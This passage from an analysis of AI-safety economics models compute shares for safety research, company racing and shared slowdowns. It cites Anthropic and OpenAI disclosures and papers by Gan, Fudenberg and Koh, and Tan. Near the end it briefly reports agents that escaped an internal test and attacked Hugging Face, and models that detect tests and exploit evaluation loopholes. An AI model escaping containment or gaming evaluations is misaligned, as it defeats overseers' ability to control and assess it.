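| Capability research, if customers later get 95% of compute | 2.1% | 0.041 | 0.019 |
| Capability research, if customers later get 45% | 1.2% | 0.041 | 0.035 |

Anthropic could probably use many of the freed chips to serve customers, since it runs its compute as one pool and is short of capacity. But it warns in its prospectus that if its needs change, it may be left with leased infrastructure poorly suited to them.

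### What moves the threshold

The 63.5% figure depends heavily on Gan's assumptions. In most of the cases below, safety research keeps 5% of compute after development ends, so customers can get at most 95%. If the threshold is above 95%, capability research is the cheaper source however many chips customers can use.

| Change to Gan's assumptions | Threshold |
|---|---|
| None | 63.5% |
| Capability research starts with 65% of compute, not 50% | 97.4% |
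| Capability research starts with 35% | 46.6% |
| Halving research compute slows research by 19%, not 29% | 98.2% |
| Halving research compute slows research by 50% | 41.1% |
| 90% of safety learning needs no dedicated compute, not 50% | 116.0% |
| Safety research is a tenth as productive | 38.2% |
| Customers may lose 34.5% of services, not 11.5% | 106.5% |
| Services rise with the fourth root of compute, not the square root | 239.9% |
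| Development takes 9 or 36 months, not 18 | About 61% |

The answer depends most on how much customers value extra compute. Gan cites estimates that when the price of AI tokens falls by 10%, customers soon use slightly more than 10% more of them. This implies that extra compute loses value much faster than the square root suggests, so customers who had already given up some chips would lose a lot by giving up more. Taking the compute from capability research would then sacrifice far less value. But these are short-term estimates, and customers may respond more strongly once they have had time to find new uses for cheap AI.

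### Why early safety work helps most

A developer that gave safety research 14.8% of compute throughout, by reducing customers' share, would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 58%. Concentrating the safety work at the start would lower it further at the same cost. One such plan, which lowers the chance to 52%, gives safety research about 26% of compute for roughly the first 12 months and 5% after that. Customers get 24% in the first year and then return to 45%.

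With twelve stages instead of two, it falls to 51%. That plan starts with more than a third of compute in safety research and reduces the share to 5% by about month 15. Customers lose less when safety work is done early, because the developer has fewer chips and weaker models then, and the knowledge protects nearly all the later development.

The twelve-stage plan reduces a full-speed risk of 25% to 14%, and a risk of 10% to about 5%. The best plan that also slows capability research lowers the risk by less than one additional percentage point in either case, so at this budget a developer could get almost all the benefit without slowing that research.

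The sacrifice is less than 0.4% of what customers would receive over five years. Gan's plan with a year-long pause sacrifices 13% but leaves a risk of only 2%. To get the risk far below 51%, a developer would have to take much more from customers, who would lose more with each additional chip than with the last. Once the cap on lost services passes about 30%, slowing capability research too requires a smaller sacrifice than taking chips only from customers, even if customers can use every freed chip. At a cap of 69%, the best plan that takes chips only from customers leaves a 30% risk, and the best plan that uses both sources leaves 21%.

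A company would not have to know how productive safety research is before choosing fixed shares. Gan tested ten sets of assumptions about safety research in which it does not also speed up capabilities. In all of them, the shares chosen in advance at the 11.5% cap came within 0.15 percentage points of the risk a fully informed regulator could achieve with fixed shares. But the risk could still be high even with the best fixed shares. If safety research were a quarter as productive as assumed and the underlying danger were unchanged, the shares chosen in advance would reduce the risk only from 97.9% to 96.8%.

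### Why Anthropic's accounts may reverse the answer

If capability research starts with more than about 64% of compute, taking compute for safety from research does less harm than taking it from customers, however much customers can use. Losing a percentage point slows research less when it starts with 65% than when it starts with 50%. Customers start with only 30% when research has 65%, so losing a point hurts them more. These effects outweigh the benefit to customers of finishing the research, which would more than triple their share.

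Gan compares this figure with the share of Anthropic's compute spending that did not go to serving paying customers, at least 73% in the first half of 2026. Gan therefore concludes that extra safety compute should come from capability research rather than from customers "who are already rationed".

As Gan acknowledges, not all of this is capability research. Without free users the share is about 66%. Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its AI research and development compute in one week of July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). If that week was typical, subtracting safety leaves about 62%, just under the 64% at which the answer reverses. Anthropic's own use of Claude would lower the share further. But the 73% is a minimum, so the true research share could still be above 64%.

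Estimates for other years fall on both sides of the reversal point. Gan cites figures of about three quarters for OpenAI in 2024, about half for OpenAI in 2025 and about 60% for Anthropic in 2025. These figures also count some safety work as research. Near the reversal point, the two sources cost about the same by Gan's measure, so the costs that Gan leaves out could easily determine which is better.

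### Profit, debt and fixed contracts

Gan counts the value of services to customers, not the money a developer earns from them, and for Anthropic the difference is large. If Anthropic had cut its paying customers' compute by 22% in the first half of 2026, as in Gan's simplest plan, and its sales had fallen in proportion, it would have lost about $3.5 billion of revenue. After savings on partner fees and marketing, its operating loss would have grown by about $2.9 billion, from $0.7 billion to about $3.6 billion.

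The same chips made up only about 6% of Anthropic's compute. Taking them from capability research would not have reduced sales at first. Gan estimates that, for a company with a 65% research share, it would delay the end of an 18-month development period by about two weeks. Taking the chips from customers would reduce profit by about $8.6 billion over those 18 months, at the sales levels of early 2026. By comparison, two weeks of Anthropic's entire revenue is about $3 billion at its October run rate. Capability research would therefore be the cheaper source unless the delay drove away many customers permanently.

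This comparison probably overstates the cost of serving customers less, because Anthropic would give up its least profitable sales first and could raise prices on the rest. If every developer served customers less, prices might rise enough to replace most of the lost revenue. The estimates of token demand that Gan cites roughly imply this, if they hold for the whole market.

A profit-seeking company might also never switch its research chips to serving customers. Gan assumes that capability research ends when AI outperforms top experts at virtually everything. A regulator would then have no reason to keep chips in research that no longer improved anything, but a company with rivals might start work on even stronger AI. Anthropic calls itself "first and foremost a research lab". If it kept half its compute in research, customers' share would stay far below 63.5%, which again favours taking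 the chips for safety work from research.

Debt makes sales today more valuable than sales later. Gan discounts future services by 3% a year, while lenders have charged some data-centre projects 7% to 10%. A higher discount rate favours taking chips from research rather than customers, because much of the cost of slower research comes at the end of the period. The effect is modest over 18 months, since a dollar received at the end is worth 96 cents today at 3% and 87 cents at 10%. Missing a revenue target could hurt more, because it could raise the interest Anthropic pays on the notes for its Broadcom leases.

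Fixed contracts matter less in the first 12 to 18 months, when the company owes the same amount whether the chips come from customers or capability research. After that, it has to pay for new orders. In Gan's scenario, compute doubles every six months regardless of sales, but a company that served fewer customers would have less money for chips, and eventually less compute for safety research too. The model therefore probably understates the cost of taking chips from customers.

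Some companies could avoid taking computing power from either customers or capability research. A developer with idle chips can use them for safety research, and one that is short of chips can rent more, if any are available. The chips in the Anthropic example cost about $520 million over six months. Even at twice that price, renting replacements would have been much cheaper than losing $2.9 billion of profit.

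### What companies have promised and disclosed

In July 2023, OpenAI promised to spend 20% of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, on controlling AI systems much smarter than people, and set up a team called Superalignment to do the work. About six people told Fortune (2024) that the team never got close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. OpenAI disbanded the team in less than a year, after its co-leads Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resigned. The New Yorker later put the team's share at 1% to 2%, on the company's oldest hardware, according to Tech Brew.

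Quartz reported that, according to one source, OpenAI had never made clear whether it had promised 20% in each of the four years or 5% a year. OpenAI later said that it had promised the compute to AI safety, not to that particular team. The promise also covered only the compute OpenAI had secured by mid-2023, so if the company's compute later quadrupled, the promised 20% would be 5% of the new total.

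OpenAI's more recent 20% figure, discussed in Constantin's *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (2026), is the extra compute used for safety monitoring and doesn't show how much compute the company gives to safety research.

Anthropic's 6% is the clearest current figure for the share of research compute that goes to safety. If that share applied to the whole first half of 2026, and all of the $5.93 billion that Anthropic spent on training, research and internal use counted as research, safety compute cost about $360 million. That is roughly 4% of the company's compute bill and 2% of its revenue. Anthropic would have to nearly quadruple that 4% to reach the 14.8% in Gan's simplest plan. In 2024, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called for an even larger share, at least a third of AI research budgets, to go to safety and ethical use.

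The 6% is a rough estimate because Anthropic based it on best-effort labels for a single week. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking three measures, including compute allocation. The company wants embedded outside evaluators to monitor these measures. It expects its own numbers to change if developers agree to slow down together.

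Anthropic has since moved people as well as compute. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had already shifted dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and monitoring, mainly from its reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference teams, and began moving more than 100 others in November. Most of those teams build new models, so capability research is probably losing the most labor. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes Amodei calling the resulting setbacks "costly delays". But if Lifland is right that the later training run postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, the delay slows progress about as much as moving one percentage point of compute out of research does in Gan's model.

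Outsiders could not easily check a promise to give safety research a fixed share of compute. Anthropic plans its compute as a whole rather than by workload, and some safety research also improves capabilities. The White House accord that six AI and chip companies signed in September calls for independent auditors, but it sets no amount of compute for safety research, so a company could comply fully without giving its safety researchers any more.

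## Can one company afford to slow down alone?

A developer with Anthropic's cash could survive slowing down alone for a year or two, but doing so would improve safety little. It alone would lose sales, while everyone, including the rivals that kept going, would benefit from any reduction in danger. In most economic models of the problem, a lone company has little reason to slow down. The models differ on whether rivals could restrain one another without a law.

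The usual starting point is *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), in which Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman showed that the value of finishing first can lead developers to neglect safety. Each developer in their model decides only once, whereas real companies watch their rivals and adjust. Newer models include these adjustments.

### Two companies and a safety line

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, study two companies that choose at every moment how fast to improve their models, from zero (a pause) to one (full speed). Safety research advances at a constant speed between those two. There is no risk of catastrophe while safety research can handle the more capable company's model. Once that model gets ahead of safety research, a catastrophe becomes possible, and the risk may grow as the gap widens. A catastrophe permanently ends both companies' profits.

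Until then, a company's own progress raises its profit at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at a smaller rate β. The outcome depends on where the hazard from racing lies relative to two thresholds:

(1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α

In an invented example, full-speed progress raises a company's own profit by 5% a month and lowers its rival's by 2.5%, and safety research can keep up with progress at half that speed. If both companies race, each one's profit grows by 2.5% a month. If both keep to half speed, each one's profit grows by 1.25% a month and there is no danger. The two thresholds are then hazards of 1.25% and 2.5% a month.

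Below 1.25%, the companies earn more by racing together than by holding back together, so a shared slowdown cannot last. Between 1.25% and 2.5%, both would prefer a shared slowdown, but a company that expects its rival to race does better by racing too. Above 2.5%, permanent racing is not stable, because a company that is ahead gains by waiting at the safety line even if its rival never slows. Avoiding the hazard is worth more to that company than the growth it gives up.

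A 10% chance of catastrophe over the 18-month development period in Gan's scenarios is equivalent to a constant risk of about 0.6% a month, a 25% chance to 1.6%, and a 75% chance to 7.7%. The companies in the example would therefore race if the 18-month risk were 10%, could either race or hold back at 25%, and would have good reason to hold back at 75%. Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25% (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*), though not for a specific 18-month period.

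Real companies might accept more danger than this, because the thresholds rise with the profit from better models. Anthropic's revenue grew more than 13% a month on average in the third quarter of 2026. But Fudenberg and Koh count only the companies' lost profits. Executives who also cared about the people a catastrophe would harm would hold back sooner.

In this model, a company that is level with its rival can't reduce the danger by slowing down alone, because the danger depends only on the more advanced company, which would then be the rival. A company that leads can reduce the danger by slowing down, but only until its rival catches up. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples from the middle range, a company with a small lead waits for its rival, and then both race. The company that waited ends up about 1.5% poorer than if it had raced from the start.

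Two companies that want to cooperate may still fail to do so if they start too late. When models are already far beyond what safety research can handle, waiting for it to catch up sacrifices too much growth and leaves the companies exposed to the existing danger for too long, so the leader does better by racing.

### What costs and debt would change

Fudenberg and Koh assume that development costs nothing. Suppose instead that racing takes 20% of a company's profit and developing at half speed takes 10%, and that companies discount future profits by 3% a month. A shared slowdown would then become more profitable than racing at a hazard of about 1.1% a month, rather than 1.25%. The threshold would fall further if training costs grew faster than profits.

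Only costs that a slower company can avoid have this effect. A company that has already contracted for its chips pays for them whether or not it slows down, so the threshold would stay close to 1.25% until the contracts ran out.

Debt pushes companies towards racing. In the model, a company that falls behind earns less but can never go bankrupt. But a company with debt has to make the same payments even when its sales fall. If slowing down on its own could bankrupt it, its shareholders might prefer to risk a catastrophe, since they would lose their whole investment either way. Expensive capital also makes distant profits worth less today. Fudenberg and Koh find that less patient companies are more inclined to race when the hazard grows with the distance from the safety line.

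A company with flexible costs and plenty of cash can slow down more easily than one with long contracts and large debts. Anthropic has plenty of cash but is also tied to long contracts.

### What one company out of three achieves

Gan (2026) is more hopeful about a lone slowdown. In the model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, each of three companies creates its own third of the danger, so even a company that is not ahead can lower the total by slowing down. Each company chooses what share of its compute to spend on capability research throughout the development period. If no catastrophe happens, every company keeps a business of equal value, and one also wins a prize worth three times as much as that business. A year's head start multiplies a company's odds of winning the prize against a rival by 2.5.

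Gan then works out how much cumulative hazard an extra month of delay must remove before a company will accept it. If one rule bound all three companies, they would together accept a month that removed 0.25%. A company in a race demands 8.3%, or 33 times as much:

*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π

Here *N* is the number of companies, *r* is the monthly discount rate, κ is the advantage from a month's head start, and π is the prize's share of everything at stake. Of the 8.3%, 0.25 percentage points come from ordinary impatience for profits, 0.5 from each company counting only its own one-third share of the danger it adds, and the remaining 7.5 from the contest for the prize.

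The last figure is not a measurement, because Gan set the strength of the contest to make racing companies put 50% of their compute into capability research, as in the AI Futures Project's scenario. The calculation shows how strong the contest would have to be to explain such a race.

At that speed, the companies finish in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule that would be most profitable for them, they take 69 months and the chance falls to 6%. If only one company adopts that slower pace, its rivals cut their research from 50% of compute to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. A company slowing down alone achieves about 27% of the risk reduction that the common rule would. If it only cut its research to 10% of compute, the chance would be 68%, compared with 52% if all three companies did.

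Gan's formula for a company's payoff also shows who gains. In the table, 100 is each company's expected worth when all three race, and "slows" means adopting the 69-month pace.

| | Chance of catastrophe | Value of the company that acts differently | Value of each other company |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three race | 75% | 100 | 100 |
| One slows, two race | 57% | 79 | 212 |
| All three slow | 6% | 332 | 332 |
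| Two slow, one races | 39% | 469 | 113 |

A company that slows alone would lose about a fifth of its value, even though the chance of avoiding a catastrophe would rise from 25% to 43%. It would finish about four years after its rivals, so its chance of winning the prize would fall from one in three to about 1%. Each rival would be worth more than twice as much, because it would face less danger and one fewer serious competitor. All three companies do best if they all slow, but any one of them would then gain by not slowing.

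These values leave out what companies earn from customers in the meantime. A company that used its research chips to serve paying customers could recover part of its loss, at least until those customers left for a rival's better model. In the earlier eight-month example, which included these earnings, slowing alone was only slightly less profitable than racing.

In Gan's main case, the contest for the prize explains most of the gap between racing and the common rule, though its share depends on the method of calculation. The chance of catastrophe would be 12% if there were no contest but each company still ignored two thirds of the danger it adds. It would be 33% if companies counted all of that danger but still competed. Averaged across the two methods, the contest explains about 65% of the gap. When the starting risk is 25%, it explains 44%.

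### Why the number of rivals matters

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn also link competition to danger in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026). According to Gan, they find that splitting an industry among more companies shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed.

Gan finds a similar effect even when each new company brings its own compute. Two companies would put 11% of their compute into capability research and face a 53% chance of catastrophe, while four would put in 95% and face an 81% chance. These results assume that another company adds no danger simply by existing. If it does, each company may do less research as the number of companies grows, but the total danger still rises in every case Gan calculated.

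Complete openness would remove the problem in Gan's model. If every company published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace set by the common rule. In practice, companies publish late and leave a lot out, and foreign developers would read the findings too.

### When greater danger does not slow the race

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026) concludes that a larger potential catastrophe does not discourage racing. In this model, the first side to deploy AI that can do everything people can takes nearly the whole prize. If the AI turns out to be uncontrollable, both sides suffer equally, whichever of them deployed it. Waiting therefore protects neither side, and the size of the catastrophe does not affect when they choose to deploy.

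Tan and Fudenberg and Koh disagree mainly about whether waiting makes anyone safer. It can in Fudenberg and Koh's model, because safety research has time to catch up. It doesn't in Tan's, where the race is already under way and each side expects the other to go ahead.

Fudenberg and Koh's assumptions seem closer to the AI industry of 2026 than Tan's. Companies in second place still earn billions, and large customers such as Microsoft use several developers' models. Tan also predicts that smaller disasters would not slow a race, yet OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training after the summer's incidents. But those pauses mostly lasted weeks, and Tan's model may fit better if one company nears a lead that no rival could overcome.

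Tan proposes making developers liable for the harm they cause, or requiring the winner to share its profits. Liability would be hard to enforce for the worst outcomes. Nolan reported that Anthropic told investors the insurance industry as a whole might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Profit-sharing looks more promising in Gan's model. If a head start were half as valuable, companies would cut their research to about 8% of compute, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 49%.

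### Anthropic's conditions for slowing down

Anthropic once promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, whatever its competitors did. It removed that commitment from its safety policy on 24 February 2026. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* reports that the new version relies on regular risk reports, some outside review and goals that Anthropic calls ambitious but nonbinding. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that it no longer made sense to "make unilateral commitments…if competitors are blazing ahead".

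The newsletter Memorandum reported that the policy still allows a pause, but only if Anthropic leads the field and the risk of catastrophe is material. Fudenberg and Koh's model partly supports the first condition, since a company that is behind or level with its rivals cannot reduce the danger by stopping. In practice, that condition may rarely apply, because no developer has stayed ahead for long and several companies can each deny being the leader and keep racing.

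In June, Anthropic published a report that supported preserving the option to slow down. According to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, the report said the company would pause only if its frontier competitors verifiably did the same. It came out days after Anthropic had filed confidentially to go public, Bloomberg reported in *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026).

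Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as repeating this position. The company warns investors that its caution may cause it to lose ground to less careful rivals, TechCentral.ie reported. It also admits that new models could arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them, according to the CBS News article *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. A company facing this risk has a strong reason to want a slower pace, and Anthropic asks for one that binds its rivals.

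Some also argue that falling behind would be unsafe. Anthropic argues that it has to make AI more powerful in order to make it safer, according to The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models*. Researchers do learn more from strong models than from weak ones, and a careful company that dropped out would leave the frontier to others. But each competitor can say the same about itself, and the argument is a better reason to stay close to the frontier than to advance as fast as possible.

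### Who could order a slowdown

Anthropic's managers have unusual freedom to slow down. The company is a public benefit corporation, so the law requires it to balance shareholders' financial interests with the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI. Directors of an ordinary company would find it harder to justify giving up billions to benefit people who are neither its customers nor its owners.

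Public shareholders also have little power to overrule them. Anthropic's seven co-founders control a special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, elects the majority of the board. Mowshowitz says the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, which he considers a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

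Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might value Anthropic's shares less because of its public-benefit duties. Investors can sell their shares even if they cannot vote the founders out, and employees who are paid partly in shares can leave. Still, Anthropic gave up its pledge to pause alone nine months before it had any public shareholders, which suggests that it was more worried about its competitors than about its owners.

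TechCentral.ie noted that Anthropic gets substantially all its revenue from its AI tools, while Google and Meta have advertising and Microsoft has its cloud business. By that measure, Google could afford to slow down alone more easily than Anthropic or OpenAI.

### The companies and governments that disagree

Fudenberg and Koh assume that both companies agree about the danger, but real companies can disagree. One that believes the hazard is below the lower threshold will want to race whatever the others do. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied in September that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, according to ETV Bharat.

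A single company that doesn't slow down would not necessarily undermine a slowdown immediately. If it trails the leaders, as Meta did in 2026, it adds no danger in Fudenberg and Koh's model until it catches up. A long slowdown would give it time to catch up, and the leaders would then have to speed up again or accept losing their lead.

President Trump's rejection of Amodei's call may be a bigger obstacle, because a rule that binds every American developer needs the government. Gan points out that the White House accord, which Trump signed with six companies in September, sets no penalties and no limit on speed, so each company would still gain as much from racing.

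Better safety work under the accord could still lower the danger, but faster development might offset part of the benefit. Suppose audits led every company to raise safety research from 5% of compute to 25%. In Gan's model, racing companies would respond by putting all their remaining compute into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75% to 54%. If the companies also followed a common rule on capability research, it would fall to 4%. Real companies need some compute to serve customers, so the model probably exaggerates how much they would shift to capability research.

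### What would make a shared slowdown hold

In Fudenberg and Koh's middle range, companies can restrain each other by threatening to race. Each holds back as long as the other does, but if either breaks the arrangement, both race forever. This works only if they can detect a breach in time.

Companies may not see a rival's progress right away, because companies use their best models internally before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh consider a case where progress stays hidden for a fixed period before release. A cheating company can build a lead throughout that delay, and it keeps the lead after its rival responds. In the invented example above, with a hazard of 1.6% a month, a shared slowdown would survive a delay of up to about 17 months. At 1.3%, it would break down if the delay exceeded about two months. If the hazard is below the lower threshold, the slowdown fails even without a delay,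 and if it is above the upper one, the slowdown can survive any delay.

Two months is not long for a company to keep a model internal, and in August Anthropic had a model it did not plan to release. The calculation also treats internal models as harmless until they are released, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July had escaped from an internal test.

Embedded evaluators could shorten the delay by reporting how capable a company's unreleased models are. This could make it safe for each company to agree to a slowdown, and the evaluators could then check that companies kept to it. But their findings would have to reach the other companies, or a regulator that could act on them, and the evaluators would need fuller access than companies have given them so far. The White House accord does not require companies to publish their audit results.

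Evaluators also need something they can measure reliably. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in the *International AI Safety Report* that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so testers may miss dangerous capabilities. A limit on research compute would be easier to check, because evaluators can see what the chips are doing without relying on the model's behaviour. But they would still have to tell capability research from safety research.

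A law would prevent companies from leaving a slowdown arrangement when it becomes expensive, as they can when it is voluntary. Bengio and colleagues found that most AI risk management was still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to make some practices legal requirements. Even a binding rule would reduce the risk less than Gan's 69-month plan if fear of foreign rivals limited the delay. With a maximum delay of 12 months, the best rule for all companies would leave a 47% chance of catastrophe, compared with 57% if one company alone slowed almost to a halt.

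Without a law, the companies would have to agree among themselves to slow down, which could break competition law. US authorities judge qualifying research ventures and standard-setting by a "rule of reason", weighing the benefits against the harm to competition instead of condemning the arrangement automatically. Gan thinks regulators could distinguish standards for safety and the pace of research from agreements on prices or output, but does not claim that an exemption would be harmless. The law firm Crowell & Moring says that even the White House accord, under which the companies will meet regularly to set safety standards, may raise antitrust concerns.

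The authorities would have reason to be suspicious, because a shared slowdown could raise the companies' profits. Critics such as Cory Doctorow and Ben Horowitz have warned that government intervention could mainly protect established firms. Evaluators who told each company about its rivals' unreleased models might also help the companies coordinate prices or product launches. The evaluators could reduce that risk by reporting the details only to a regulator, which would tell the other companies just whether everyone was keeping to the limit.
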